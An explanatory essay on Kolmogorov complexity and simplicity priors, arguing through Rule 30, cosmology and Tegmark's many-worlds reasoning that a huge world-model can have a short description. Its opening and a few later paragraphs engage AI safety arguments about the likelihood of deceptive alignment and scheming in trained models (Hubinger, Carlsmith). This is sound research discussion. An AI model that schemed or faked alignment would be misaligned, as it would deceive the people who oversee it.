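# Why a large world-model need not have a long description under a simplicity prior

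## What a simplicity prior charges for

A simplicity prior assigns probabilities to hypotheses before any evidence comes in. It treats each hypothesis as a computer program and gives longer programs less probability. Ray Solomonoff proposed the best-known version in 1964 as part of a general theory of prediction. Sterkenburg (2026) notes in *Solomonoff Induction* that the theory has recently regained some attention from researchers trying to understand deep learning. Writers on AI risk use the same kind of prior, usually informally, to guess what sort of system training is likely to produce.

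That informal use can lead people to overlook that a simplicity prior penalises the length of the shortest program for a thing, and that a huge thing can have a short program. They reason that a capable agent has to predict how the world will respond to its actions, so it must contain a model of the world, which must be huge because the world is. Since a simplicity prior disfavours complicated things, they conclude that a capable agent is very improbable under it. Their premises may all be true, but they don't show that the model needs a long program.

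A listener made this mistake at a 2022 talk by Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher. The talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, compared several kinds of AI model by how many bits it takes to specify each. The listener objected that one kind had to represent its own goals, the training process and the reasoning that links them, "such that the model should be larger". Hubinger answered that he was asking only how difficult the model is to specify, not how large it is. He was right about what a simplicity prior measures, but that doesn't show that he counted the bits correctly.

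Each extra bit halves the prior probability, so miscounting the bits can change it drastically. Counting a one-gigabyte world-model by its size on disk multiplies the agent's prior probability by 2^−8,000,000,000. If a 10,000-bit program can generate the same model, the factor is no worse than about 2^−10,000. A large world-model therefore *need not* have a long description, although many large objects do.

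### Programs, bits and the choice of computer

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes a fixed universal computer output x and halt. A universal computer is one that can run any program that any other computer can run. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses the version in which every program is self-delimiting, meaning that it marks its own end, so no program can be the beginning of another. The conditional complexity K(x|y) is the length of the shortest such program that outputs x when it can also read a second string, y, whose bits don't count toward the program's length. K(x|y) can be far smaller than K(x). For example, a detailed photograph may take millions of bits to specify, and so may its negative, but a program that can read the photograph needs only an instruction to invert it.

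The prior treats the computer's input as a stream of fair coin flips. The computer runs a particular program p only if the flips match every bit of p, so the program's probability is 2^−|p|, where |p| is its length in bits. Because the programs are self-delimiting, these probabilities sum to at most 1. A hypothesis's weight is the sum of the weights of all the programs that yield it, so it is at least 2^−K, where K is the length of the shortest one. A program's weight depends only on its length, so two 500-bit programs get the same weight even if one halts at once and the other runs for longer than the age of the universe and prints an enormous output.

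The essay *K-complexity is silly; use cross-entropy instead* objects to looking at the shortest program alone, because a function can also be simple by having very many programs. It recommends a measure that counts all of them, giving shorter ones more weight. The extra programs can only add to the weight that the shortest one supplies. They may add more to a rival hypothesis, so counting them can change a comparison, but it does not introduce a penalty for the size of a world-model.

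The choice of computer matters more. Finzi and colleagues give the standard result, the invariance theorem: for any two universal computers, the complexities of a string differ by at most a constant that depends on the computers and not on the string. The constant is roughly the length of a program that makes one computer imitate the other. Sterkenburg explains why the theorem doesn't settle the matter, though people often cite it as if it did. For two fixed computers, the complexities per symbol converge over longer and longer stretches of a sequence. But if someone fixes the string first and then picks the computers, the gap "can be literally anything". For example, one can build a universal computer on which the bit 1 prints the complete works of Shakespeare, provided that all its other programs start with 0.

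Carlsmith, in *Simplicity arguments for scheming*, raises the same worry about arguments concerning AI systems, and is unsure when such constants matter. A reasonable rule is to distrust differences of a few dozen bits, since a change of programming language could reverse them. A gap between hundreds of bits and millions should be taken seriously, provided the computer is an ordinary one, not designed around the answer. The Shakespeare computer fails this condition because its design already contains Shakespeare.

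Nobody can compute K in general. Any working program gives an upper bound, because the shortest program is at most as long as that one. Lower bounds are much harder to prove. Finzi and colleagues cite a 1974 theorem by Gregory Chaitin: for any formal system of proof, there is a limit L such that no proof in the system can show that a specific string has complexity greater than L. They add that on typical machines L is often no more than a few thousand bits. So no such proof could establish that a particular world-model's shortest description is a billion bits long. Someone may still have good grounds for believing it, but a large file is weak evidence, since its size is only an upper bound.

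Sterkenburg's work casts doubt on the use of simplicity priors in general. He shows that Solomonoff's predictors can equally well come from feeding the machine input from a source quite unlike fair coin flips, in which case the link between short programs and high probability disappears. He argues that the predictors are provably reliable because they give some weight to every hypothesis in a very broad class, and it isn't clear what Occam's razor (the principle of preferring simpler explanations) adds to that. If he is right, we can learn less from a simplicity prior about which hypotheses are true than its users tend to suppose. That would weaken arguments both for and against large world-models, but it wouldn't change the bit counts.

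Carlsmith also warns against what he calls "trivial simplicity", in which "simpler" just means "more probable beforehand". It is circular to call a huge agent complex because it seems implausible, and then cite its complexity as evidence against it. Program length is at least a measure that doesn't depend on how plausible the agent seems.

### Paying for a model and for what it leaves out

Most hypotheses about real data do not reproduce the data exactly, so a two-part code specifies a model H and then specifies the data x given that model. The total length is L(H) − log₂ P(x|H), where L(H) is the number of bits needed to describe the model and P(x|H) is the probability the model assigns to the data. Suppose someone wants to record a million tosses of a bent coin that lands heads nine times in ten. Writing out the tosses directly takes 1,000,000 bits. Stating the 90 per cent figure takes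 perhaps 10 bits, and an efficient code that uses it needs about 469,000 bits for the tosses, so adding the model shortens the total description by about 531,000 bits.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, counted bits the same way for neural networks. Their data were the labels in classification tasks, such as the name of the object in each image, with the images given. A trained network assigns a probability to each possible label. Arithmetic coding, a standard method, can use those probabilities to store all the true labels in −Σ log₂ p(yᵢ|xᵢ) + 2 bits, where p(yᵢ|xᵢ) is the probability the network gave to the right label for item i. They then add K(p) bits to describe the network, another 2 log₂ K(p) bits so that the decoder can tell where that description stops, and a small constant.

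For 50,000 images in ten classes, the direct method of writing out every label takes about 166,000 bits. Goldblum and colleagues beat the direct method by a wide margin on standard image collections and on most of the tables of data they tried, even after paying for the compressed network and the code that unpacks it. Their formula also shows why a large model can be worth its price. The network's cost comes once, however many items there are, so its share per item shrinks towards zero as the dataset grows. (Prequential coding, a different method, has the network learn from each item just after coding it, and so never sends the weights at all.)

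### Four meanings of "big"

People call a model big for different reasons, most of which don't affect its probability under a simplicity prior. One is the length of its output. A program that prints 2^1,000 ones needs only a loop and about 10 bits to state the exponent, yet its output would not fit in the observable universe.

A program can use far more memory than its length or output would suggest. One that counts the primes below a trillion by writing down every number and crossing out the multiples of each prime keeps a trillion marks in memory, but its instructions fit on a few lines and its answer has eleven digits. Running time is just as loosely related to length. A program that counts to 2^1,000 and then prints a single 1 is about the same length as one that counts to 2^500 first, but takes about 2^500 times as long to run. The plain 2^−|p| rule has no penalty for computation, though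 some other priors, such as the speed prior, add one.

The fourth sense, parameter count, causes the most trouble in discussions of AI. A neural network's parameters, or weights, are the numbers adjusted during training, and current networks have billions or more. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, calls parameter counting "a poor proxy for model complexity", because complexity depends on how the parameters shape the function the network computes. One of his examples is the Gaussian process, a standard tool for fitting smooth curves, which can be equivalent to a sum of infinitely many basis functions, each with its own weight. Such a model has infinitely many parameters, yet a one-line formula specifies it.

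An ordinary network with a trillion weights can also have a short description. If a random-number generator sets the weights from a 64-bit seed, the description needs only the generator, the network's layout and the seed. Training moves information from the data into the weights, which may lengthen the description, but the untrained network shows that the number of weights alone doesn't determine the description's length.

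Carlsmith separates two measures that often go by the same name. "Re-writing simplicity" is the length of the program that would result from rewriting a network's algorithm in a language like Python. "Parameter simplicity" is, roughly, how few parameters the network uses to carry out the algorithm. He often prefers the second because parameters are a resource that training actually has to deal with. Under that measure, a model that uses more parameters is less simple by definition, and the listener's objection to Hubinger would have some force. But showing that a model uses more parameters doesn't show that its program would be longer. The two may go together in practice, but that needs evidence.

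### Why computing adds almost nothing

A short program can have a large output because computation is nearly free in this accounting. Let f be any procedure that a program can carry out. Then

K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c

where c is a constant that depends only on the choice of computer. The proof is a recipe. Write down the shortest program for x, then the shortest program for f, and put in front of them a fixed instruction that runs the first and hands its output to the second. Because both programs mark their own ends, they need no separator. The combined program outputs f(x), and its length is the right-hand side of the inequality. How long f takes to run appears nowhere.

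The inequality gives an upper bound, and the true value can be much lower. If f discards information, for instance by replacing every string with an equally long string of zeros, the output may be much simpler than the input.

If a short program can build the capable agent's world-model, the description length of the whole agent is at most the length of that program, plus the length of whatever else the agent needs, plus a constant. The model can grow as large as memory allows without raising this bound. If the agent learned its model from observations instead, the bound is the length of the learning program plus the length of the observations plus a constant. The observations add only the bits that nothing shorter can reproduce. Street names and the outcomes of old elections may well add some, if no compact rule generates them. Because the added length comes from those particular facts,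 the size of the finished model is a bad guide to it.

Kolmogorov complexity (K) leaves out computation, which Finzi and colleagues regard as a defect for some purposes. A person or machine with limited time can learn a great deal by working out the consequences of simple premises, but almost none of what they learn this way adds to K. Finzi and colleagues therefore propose a measure that takes a time limit into account.

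### Weights, function and outputs

A neural network's "description length" can mean the length of a description of at least three things: its exact weights, the function that maps any input to the network's answer, or only its outputs on some fixed list of inputs. These lengths can be very different.

Specifying a network's exact weights usually takes the most bits, and some of those bits have no bearing on the function the network computes. For example, if the 1,000 hidden units in a layer are reordered along with their connections, the network still computes exactly the same function. There are 1,000 factorial orderings, so specifying one takes about 8,530 bits, which a description of the function doesn't need. A network might also contain a million random weights leading into units that never affect the answer. Those weights would be nearly incompressible, but they wouldn't make the function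 more complicated.

The weights and the network's layout together determine the function, so by the inequality for computed outputs, the function's shortest description is at most as long as that of the weights and layout, plus a constant. Wilson turns this into a practical measurement by taking the layout A as given, compressing the trained network h, and measuring the size of the file. If the file has C bits, then K(h|A) is at most about C + 2 log₂ C. For a file of a million bits, the second term is only about 40 bits. The result is necessarily only an upper bound, but it is based on the compressed size, which can be much smaller than a raw count of parameters at 16 or 32 bits each.

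Describing the outputs can take even fewer bits than describing the function. Given the inputs, a program for the function computes all the outputs, so K(outputs|inputs) is at most the complexity of the function plus a constant. It can also be much lower. If an elaborate image classifier is given only photographs of cats and labels them all correctly, a one-line program could print the same list of labels.

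Arguments about which network training will find often shift between these objects. Hubinger's stated measure, the length of the code needed to write down a network's algorithm, is closest to the second, though different algorithms can compute the same function. People seldom need a claim about exact weights, but a figure like "a trillion parameters" describes only the weights.

### Most large things are not simple

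Most large objects still have no short description. There are 2^n strings of n bits, but fewer than 2^(n−k) programs shorter than n − k bits. Each program outputs at most one string, so only a tiny fraction of the strings can have a program that saves more than k bits. Goldblum and colleagues state that, for an n-bit string x chosen uniformly at random, the chance that K(x) is at most n − k is no more than 2^(1−k). Among strings of a million bits, no more than about one in 500,000 can be shortened by at least 20 bits. For 100 bits, the fraction is below one in 10^29.

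A typical large string has no description appreciably shorter than itself, so a prior of 2^−|p|, where |p| is the length of the description p, gives it almost no weight. If a world-model's contents resembled a random string, the agent would indeed be improbable.

The counting argument applies to strings picked at random, but real data are very different. Goldblum and colleagues compressed real datasets and rejected, with very high confidence, the hypothesis that the labels were uniform random draws. Compressing a single dataset by a few hundred bits is enough to reject it, because so few strings can be compressed that much. Their result does not establish the length of a world-model's shortest description, but it does show that we cannot infer from the model's size alone whether that description is long or short. We have to count the bits in each case.

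### Rule 30, counted in bits

Description length is easiest to count for a system whose rule is fully known. Rule 30 is a cellular automaton, a row of black and white cells. At each step, every cell takes a new colour that depends on its current colour and its two neighbours' colours. Three cells have eight possible colour combinations, so a complete rule is a list of eight new colours, or 8 bits. With 1 for black and 0 for white, Rule 30's list is 00011110, which is 30 in binary. A single black cell grows into 111, then 11001, then 1101111, and the pattern becomes so irregular that most people would take large patches of it for noise.

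Each row is two cells wider than the one above, so the first 1,000 rows form a triangle of 1 + 3 + 5 + … + 1,999 = 1,000,000 cells. Its description consists of 8 bits for the rule, about 10 bits for the number of rows (1,000 is just under 2^10), and a fixed interpreter that applies rules of this type, starting from one black cell. A self-delimiting code for the number of rows takes a few more bits.

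The interpreter is not large. In Python, the following prints the whole triangle:

```
x=1
for i in range(1000):print(bin(x)[2:]);x^=2*x|4*x
```

The program is 53 characters long, including the line break, or 424 bits at 8 bits per character. It computes the rule with arithmetic instead of looking it up in a table, with the same result. With Python as the fixed computer, K of the triangle is therefore at most about 424 bits, compared with 1,000,000 bits for listing the cells. A shorter program may well exist, in which case K is lower.

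Running the automaton for 2,000 rows quadruples the number of cells to 4,000,000. The row count needs 11 bits instead of 10, because 2,000 is just under 2^11. Running it for a million rows gives a trillion cells and a row count of 20 bits. The number of cells grows as the square of the number of rows, while the description grows as the logarithm of that number.

If we replace the single black cell with a random row of 1,000 cells, and join the row's two ends into a ring so that the width stays the same, a thousand rows again make 1,000,000 cells. The program now has to include the starting row, which takes about 1,000 bits, and the width, which takes about 10 more.

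| Starting row | Rows | Cells | Bits besides the fixed interpreter |
|---|---|---|---|
| One black cell | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | about 18 |
| One black cell | 2,000 | 4,000,000 | about 19 |
| Random ring of 1,000 cells | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | about 1,028 |
| Random ring of 1,000 cells | 2,000 | 2,000,000 | about 1,029 |

Those 1,000 bits are almost certainly unavoidable. By the counting argument, nearly every row of 1,000 random cells has a complexity close to 1,000 bits or more. The starting row can be recovered from the finished picture by keeping only the top line, so by the inequality for computed outputs, the picture cannot be much simpler than the row. In physics, too, a theory's laws and its initial conditions add separately to the length of the description. In this example, the random start accounts for nearly all of the description beyond the interpreter, and doubling the length of the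 run adds only about one more bit.

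## The physical universe: short laws and a vast state

Physicists describe the universe in much the same way as the triangle of cells that Rule 30 produces. Instead of the rule they have the laws of physics, instead of the first row they have the state of things shortly after the big bang, and instead of the number of rows they have the time since then. If the laws are deterministic and a computer can run them, a program with these three parts generates the present state of everything. By the inequality for computed outputs,

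K(present state) ≤ K(laws) + K(early state) + K(running time) + c

where c is again a constant that depends only on the choice of computer. Nobody could build a computer big enough to run the program, but that makes no difference to its length. Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, pictures the output as the data file of a high-resolution 3D film of the whole universe.

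### Ten pages of laws

Hutter, a computer scientist, also roughly estimated the length of the laws. He combined the Standard Model, which covers every known particle and every force except gravity, with Einstein's theory of gravity. The equations fit on one line, and the twenty or so measured constants bring the total to about a page. Defining the symbols takes a second page, and the underlying mathematics, such as sets and real numbers, takes a third. A working simulation would need perhaps ten pages of C code, about 20,000 bytes or 160,000 bits. Hutter guesses that the shortest program might be only a tenth as long.

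Hutter calls these figures a rule-of-thumb guess. The two theories are also probably inconsistent with each other, and they don't predict the outcomes of random quantum events. But even if the laws needed a thousand times his ten pages, they would take only 160 million bits, or 20 megabytes.

Hutter argues that the constants need to be specified only to limited accuracy, even if they have infinitely many digits, because observations have limited accuracy too. With n observations, each constant typically needs about ½ log₂ n bits, plus a small fixed amount. For 10^24 observations, that is about 40 bits each, or 800 bits for twenty constants. This is enough to predict measurements, but a program that had to reproduce the exact history of the universe might need many more digits, since tiny differences can grow. Nobody knows whether the exact values have a short description.

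Specifying the running time takes very few bits. A natural unit is the Planck time, about 5.4 × 10^−44 seconds, the scale at which gravity and quantum effects become equally important. The universe is about 14 billion years old, or about 8 × 10^60 Planck times. Writing a number of that size takes 203 bits, and doubling the universe's age would add one more.

### Writing out the present state

Physicists usually use entropy to work out how many bits it would take to list the present state directly, without using the laws or the history. Entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements are compatible with a system's large-scale features, such as its temperature and volume. Singling out one of W such arrangements takes log₂ W bits. This equals S/(k ln 2), where S is the entropy and k is Boltzmann's constant.

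In *Computational capacity of the universe*, Lloyd used this conversion to calculate the maximum amount of information the universe could hold. He got about 10^90 bits for matter and energy, and about 10^120 bits with gravity included. For the first figure, he assumed that all the matter had turned into radiation.

In *A New Census of the Universe's Entropy*, Profumo, Colombo-Murphy and colleagues (2024) estimated the current entropy of the universe's contents. The cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the early universe, has an entropy of 5.2 × 10^89 k. Supermassive black holes have far more, about 8.6 × 10^101 k, though the uncertainty is large. The cosmic event horizon, the boundary of the region from which light can ever reach us, has about 3 × 10^122 k, if the universe's expansion keeps accelerating as it does now.

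| What the bits specify | Bits |
|---|---|
| Age of the universe in Planck times | about 203 |
| Known laws, at Hutter's guess for the shortest program | about 16,000 |
| Known laws, as a ten-page program | about 160,000 |
| Exact state of the microwave background | about 7.5 × 10^89 |
| Exact state of the supermassive black holes | about 1.2 × 10^102 |
| Exact state of the cosmic event horizon | about 4.3 × 10^122 |

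*On the similarity of Information Energy to Dark Energy* counts about 10^88 particles of all kinds and assigns each roughly a thousand bits in a classical simulation, for a total near 10^91 bits. Vopson (2021), in *Estimation of the information contained in the visible matter of the universe*, estimates only 6 × 10^80 bits. He counts only matter particles and gives each 1.5 bits of information about itself, far too little to record its position. A reasonable working figure for matter and radiation is 10^90 bits. The black-hole and horizon figures are much larger, but they are counts of states whose microscopic nature physicists don't yet understand.

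The direct listing is therefore about 10^85 times as long as the ten pages of laws, but its length is only an upper bound on K. *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems* (Aaronson, Carroll and Ouellette, 2014) cites the standard result that a string drawn at random from a computable probability distribution has a Kolmogorov complexity close to the distribution's entropy. If the present state were a random draw from all the arrangements that look like it, any description of it would need about 10^90 bits. But it developed from an earlier state according to laws, so it may be no more random than the noisy-looking patches of Rule 30.

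### Tegmark's argument that the universe is simple

In *Does the Universe in Fact Contain Almost No Information?*, the cosmologist Max Tegmark (1996) argues that the universe's algorithmic information, his term for Kolmogorov complexity, may be close to zero. He applies this measure to the universe's wavefunction. A wavefunction assigns a complex number, called an amplitude, to every possible configuration of a system. The wavefunction's complexity is the length of the shortest program that can compute the amplitude of any configuration to any requested accuracy.

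Tegmark begins by assuming that the early wavefunction was simple. Cosmologists often model the early universe's density as a random field that has the same statistics everywhere and in every direction. If the field is also Gaussian, a single function of distance describes its whole probability distribution. The vacuum state of a quantum field theory is also simple, because defining the theory already defines its vacuum. Tegmark finds it plausible that the universe started in something like a vacuum state, but he doesn't derive this.

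Heisenberg's uncertainty principle prevents a simple early state from being perfectly uniform and unchanging. Tegmark compares such a state to a pencil balanced on its tip. In classical physics the pencil could stay up forever, but in quantum mechanics its position and momentum can't both be exact, so it has to fall. Similarly, the early universe must have been in a superposition of many slightly different densities at each point.

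Gravity then amplified the small differences. A slightly denser region pulls in more matter, which makes it denser and strengthens its pull, so two nearly identical starting points can end in very different arrangements of galaxies. The early superposition of nearly identical states therefore became a superposition of very different ones. In some of them, the Earth forms a metre further north than in others.

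The total wavefunction, however, evolved under the deterministic Schrödinger equation. The early wavefunction, the equation and the running time still specify it completely, so its description has hardly grown. If the early wavefunction was symmetric across locations, the present one is too, and it contains planets at every location with equal weight. The clumping appears only as correlations, so if there is rock at one point, there is probably rock a metre away.

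Errors in a chaotic simulation grow exponentially, but Tegmark argues that the wavefunction itself doesn't evolve chaotically, because the Schrödinger equation is linear. A program can therefore compute it to any chosen accuracy in a finite number of steps.

The last step in the argument is that decoherence makes the universe look complicated from inside. Large objects constantly interact with their surroundings, which prevents observers from seeing superpositions of different arrangements. Even the weak radiation of the microwave background can fix a bowling ball's position to within a small fraction of an atom's radius. Each observer therefore sees one branch of the wavefunction, with stars in definite and apparently random places, and describing that branch takes an enormous number of bits.

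### How a part can need more bits than the whole

Tegmark illustrates the argument with the Mandelbrot set, an intricate shape in the plane of complex numbers. A point c belongs to the set if z stays bounded when we start from z = 0 and repeatedly replace z with z² + c. This rule translates almost directly into a short program, so a picture of the set has a short description at any resolution.

A program that draws a close-up of the set can be longer than one that draws the whole set, because it must also specify where to zoom in. If someone picks the centre of the close-up at random and gives both coordinates to 1,000 binary digits, the obvious program is about 2,000 bits longer.

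Tegmark's clearest example compares the interval from 0 to 1 with a single number in it. A short program can list all the numbers between 0 and 1 that have a given number of binary digits. For a million digits, the program needs a fixed set of instructions and about 20 bits to state the number of digits. But a typical number on that list takes about a million bits to specify. With unlimited digits the gap becomes infinite, since almost no real number can be generated by a finite program.

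He applies this to quantum mechanics with an imaginary experimenter, Angélica, who measures the spins of n silver atoms. Each spin is equally likely to come out up or down, and she writes the results as a string of zeros and ones. If the wavefunction never collapses, it ends up containing all 2^n possible strings, each with a version of Angélica who has just written it down. The total state can be described with little more than the value of n, although the string a typical Angélica sees takes n bits to describe.

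Tegmark later applied the same reasoning to larger collections of universes. *The Multiverse Hierarchy* (2009) points out that a few equations describe the set of all solutions to Einstein's equations, while describing a particular solution also takes vast amounts of initial data. *The Mathematical Universe* (2007) argues that if a complete description of our observable universe requires 10^100 bits, then either the basic theory is at least that long or we live in a multiverse. This follows if the initial data count as part of the theory and nothing happens by chance. But by Chaitin's theorem, nobody could prove that a particular description of the universe needs anywhere near 10^100 bits, so the premise would have to rest on weaker evidence than proof.

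### Paying for the initial conditions

Tegmark's conclusion depends heavily on the early state. If the laws can be run backwards, as the Schrödinger equation can, a program can compute either the early state or the present state from the other. The complexities of the two states can then differ by at most the number of bits needed to specify the laws and the running time, plus a constant. With Hutter's figure for the laws, this limit is around 160,000 bits. So if the early state was random and took 10^90 bits to specify, the present state also takes about 10^90 bits, however short the laws are.

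Cosmologists often say that the universe began in a state of very low entropy, but Profumo and colleagues explain why this does not show that it was simple. The early universe was extremely smooth, with temperature differences of only about one part in 100,000. Its entropy was low compared with what it would have been if its matter had collapsed into black holes. But the heat of the early plasma still had a great deal of entropy, and the entropy of radiation stays nearly constant as the universe expands. So the particles and radiation in the plasma already had something like 2^(10^90) possible arrangements. The smoothness removes the enormous number of bits associated with black holes, but specifying the exact state of the plasma still takes most of the 10^90 bits.

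Those bits may have a simpler origin. In the theory of inflation, a brief period of extremely rapid expansion came before the hot plasma. According to Profumo and colleagues, the universe contained a nearly uniform field with negligible thermal entropy during this period. When inflation ended, the field decayed into particles, and the entropy density rose by a factor of about e^(3N), where N is between 50 and 60, or about 10^65 to 10^78.

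If the decay was deterministic, this huge rise in entropy added almost nothing to K. Entropy measures how many arrangements look the same at large scales, so it can increase while the exact state remains computable from an earlier one. Aaronson, in *The First Law of Complexodynamics*, notes that a deterministic system's Kolmogorov complexity can grow only with the logarithm of its running time. In a system with real randomness, it can grow much faster. Inflation therefore makes Tegmark's simple early state more believable for the total wavefunction, but it doesn't give any single branch a short description.

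### Moving the bits into the data

A hypothesis can give a probability distribution over the initial conditions instead of stating them exactly, as cosmologists do with random fields. The hypothesis is then short, and the bits still needed to record one exact history are counted in the second term of the two-part code, −log₂ P(x|H).

In Aaronson, Carroll and Ouellette's toy model of cream mixing into coffee, describing the state can take far more bits than describing the laws. The simulation starts from a simple arrangement and swaps particles by a simple random rule. Describing the set of typical states it can reach takes only a few bits, and that number grows with the logarithm of the system's size. Almost all the remaining bits specify which of those states occurred, which takes about log₂ |S| bits for a set of |S| states.

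A simplicity prior depends only on the first term. The second enters later, when we assess how well the hypothesis predicted what people observed. Hutter adds that a comparison of two theories can leave out the bits that neither predicts, since those bits add the same amount to each theory's total. The data also include only what someone has observed. Lloyd's deliberately high estimate for the storage of all the world's computers in 2001 was 10^21 bits, so the data term in any actual comparison of theories is far below 10^90.

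A bit in the data term may still turn out to be unnecessary. Hutter gives the example of a string that begins 110010010000111111011010. The hypothesis that fair coin flips produced it is very short but needs 24 more bits to specify these 24 digits. They are also the first binary digits of π. A program for π is somewhat longer than the coin-flip hypothesis but needs no extra bits for the digits, so it gives a shorter total description once the string is long enough.

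According to Hutter, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has suggested that quantum randomness might be like this, generated by a short program. In *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012), the physicist Charles Bennett imagined replacing all the chance events in the Earth's history with pseudorandom choices from a deterministic generator. The resulting plants, animals and cities would have very little Kolmogorov complexity. Finding a generator behind quantum events would allow physicists to predict them, but nobody has found one.

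### The price of an address

Even a complete description of the universe doesn't specify where a particular observer is in it. Hutter calculated how many bits that extra information would take. He supposed that about 3 × 10^22 stars have ever existed and numbered them by the date they formed, so that the Sun's number takes about 75 bits. Picking out the Earth from eight planets takes 3 bits, and picking out one person from 7 billion takes 33, for a total of 111. One could instead use coordinates, which take about 268 bits to specify one cubic metre in the observable universe and about 59 to specify one second in its history.

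These addresses are short because they refer to a single definite history in which the Sun exists. Tegmark's wavefunction contains a vast number of histories, so an address in it also has to say which branch. Each quantum event with two equally likely outcomes adds one bit. There is no clever way around the cost, because of the inequality

K(part) ≤ K(whole) + K(address) + c

If a branch has a complexity of 10^90 bits and the whole wavefunction has a complexity of 10^5 bits, the address that picks out the branch must take nearly 10^90 bits. Tegmark's argument removes those bits from the description of everything, but a description of what an observer can see still needs them.

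Hutter gives an extreme example. Writing the whole numbers in binary one after another produces the endless string 11011100101110111…, which one line of code can generate. This string contains every finite string, including Hutter's film of the universe. But finding the film takes an address about as long as the film itself, so the string is useless for prediction. Hutter therefore compares theories by the length of the theory plus the length of the observer's address.

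Tegmark's wavefunction is much better than this string, because it gives different weights to different branches. Almost all versions of Angélica find that about half of their atoms came out up, so she can predict that before she looks. But she can't get the order of her own results from the wavefunction. An agent's world-model has the same limitation. The laws take few bits, but the position of a particular coastline has to come from an address or from observations. An agent with limited time could not predict the coastline by running the laws anyway.

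In *Is the Universe Really So Simple?*, Ćirković argues against Tegmark that only the information within a branch matters to physics, not that of the whole, because no one can observe any other kind. That is a fair objection to the word "simple". But to judge which hypothesis is probable, we have to separate the length of the hypothesis from the length of the data, and Tegmark's total wavefunction is a hypothesis.

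### When the date costs as much as the state

The running time can be specified in as few as 203 bits only because the universe is young. Bennett (2018), in *Occam's Razor, Boltzmann's Brain and Wigner's Friend*, considers a reversible cellular automaton that starts from a simple pattern. For a long time, the best description of its state is the true history: begin with this pattern, apply this rule and stop after t steps. Eventually the system reaches equilibrium, where its state looks random and has no long-range structure. If it then runs long enough, the true history is no longer the best description.

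The reason is that t itself can take about as many bits to write as the state. A system whose state takes n bits has 2^n possible states, and the time it takes to return close to its starting point also grows exponentially with its size. A typical number below 2^n takes about n bits to write. For a 1,000-bit system, specifying step 1,000 takes about 10 bits, but specifying a typical step below 2^1,000 takes about 1,000, which is enough to print the state directly. The short rule and starting pattern therefore no longer shorten the description. Bennett concludes that the true history is then no more plausible than a "print program" that contains the state word for word.

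Our universe is nowhere near that point. Its age would take 10^90 bits to state only after about 2^(10^90) Planck times, and only about 2^203 have passed so far. But Bennett sees a problem for present observers if the universe will eventually reach equilibrium and stay there. Random fluctuations would then occasionally produce a Boltzmann brain, a brain with memories of a past that never happened. Over a long enough time, such brains could vastly outnumber real observers. Bennett says that to trust their records, the universe's inhabitants must assume they live unusually early in its history. Observations can't justify that assumption, because a Boltzmann brain could seem to remember the same observations.

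### Which premises are empirical

The universe is simple only if its laws and its early state both have short descriptions. Physics supports the claim about laws very well for the phenomena it has tested, though the known theories still don't fit together and the exact values of the constants might be incompressible. Tegmark pointed out that the claim about the early state is partly testable, since astronomers can compare the distribution of galaxies with the microwave background and work back to the pattern of early density differences. They can measure the statistics of that pattern, but they will never measure the early universe's exact microscopic state.

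The claim also needs the universe to develop without real chance. Tegmark stated that his argument fails if wavefunctions really collapse when someone makes a measurement. Each spin Angélica measures would then add one bit to the state of the universe, and nothing in the past would determine that bit's value. Whether collapse happens is a difficult empirical question. Ćirković describes a thought experiment by the physicist David Deutsch that would test it by bringing two branches back together and looking for interference between them. The test would need a quantum computer that can simulate a human-level observer.

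Ćirković also objects that black holes may destroy information as they evaporate, which would conflict with the Schrödinger equation. This adds fewer bits than he suggests, because a program that discards information by a definite rule grows by just the length of the rule. Only a random element would add new bits each time it occurred. Ćirković allows that Tegmark could make a similar reply about other changes to the equation, provided they are deterministic.

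The remaining premise is that "the universe" means the total wavefunction, not just the branch we can see. Experiments might show whether the other branches exist, but they can't settle whether a description has to cover the total wavefunction or only our branch, or whether we should penalize a theory for the number of worlds it contains. Someone who believes that wavefunctions collapse can still say that the theory of the universe is short, because the outcomes of chance events belong in the data term. But on this view the universe's exact history has no short description, because it would take at least one more bit for every evenly balanced chance event that has ever happened.

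## Many worlds: whether a theory should be charged for how much it says exists

In 1957 the physicist Hugh Everett proposed a version of quantum mechanics in which the wavefunction never collapses. Tegmark (2009), in *Many Worlds in Context*, reduces Everett's theory to the single postulate that every isolated system always obeys the Schrödinger equation. Everett did not add a second postulate that the world splits at each measurement, though people often suppose he did. The branches follow from the equation, as they did when Angélica measured her silver atoms. Similar events happen all the time, so the theory implies a vast number of branches, and most people call it the many-worlds interpretation.

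The main textbook rival to many-worlds, the Copenhagen interpretation, adds a rule that a measurement leaves one outcome and removes the rest. Both predict the same results for every experiment carried out so far. Barbado and Del Santo (2023) count the "huge ontological cost" of many-worlds among its known problems, though their own objection is different. Occam's razor is the principle that we should not multiply entities beyond necessity, and it is hard to think of a theory that posits more entities than many-worlds.

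### The case for counting things

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity* distinguishes the elegance of a theory's principles from its parsimony about what exists. The two often conflict. By postulating Neptune before anyone had seen it, astronomers added a planet but avoided complicating the laws of motion. Parsimony can mean fewer kinds of thing (qualitative) or fewer things of each kind (quantitative). The philosopher David Lewis favoured fewer kinds but recognised "no presumption whatever in favour of quantitative parsimony".

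If Lewis was right, the complaint against many-worlds fails, because the other branches contain the same kinds of particles as ours. The critics need a reason to prefer theories with fewer things, not just fewer kinds of thing. Nolan (1997), in *Quantitative Parsimony*, offers one from the history of physics. In the early twentieth century, physicists found that a nucleus lost more energy in beta decay than the emitted electron carried away. Wolfgang Pauli suggested that an unseen particle, later named the neutrino, took the rest. One neutrino per decay would account for the missing energy, but so would two, or seventeen million, each with a smaller share. Each version adds one new kind of particle, and no known experiment could have distinguished them.

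Nolan argues that if the number of things a theory posits didn't matter, Pauli and Enrico Fermi should have suspended judgement about how many neutrinos there were. Instead they took one as the natural answer, and it seems wrong to fault them for it. By the same reasoning, if one theory explains our observations with a single world and another needs countless worlds of the same kind, we should prefer the first. This gives the complaint against many-worlds more support than a gut reaction to a strange idea. But Nolan doesn't claim that numbers outweigh other virtues, so a defender of many-worlds can still reply that its laws are simpler.

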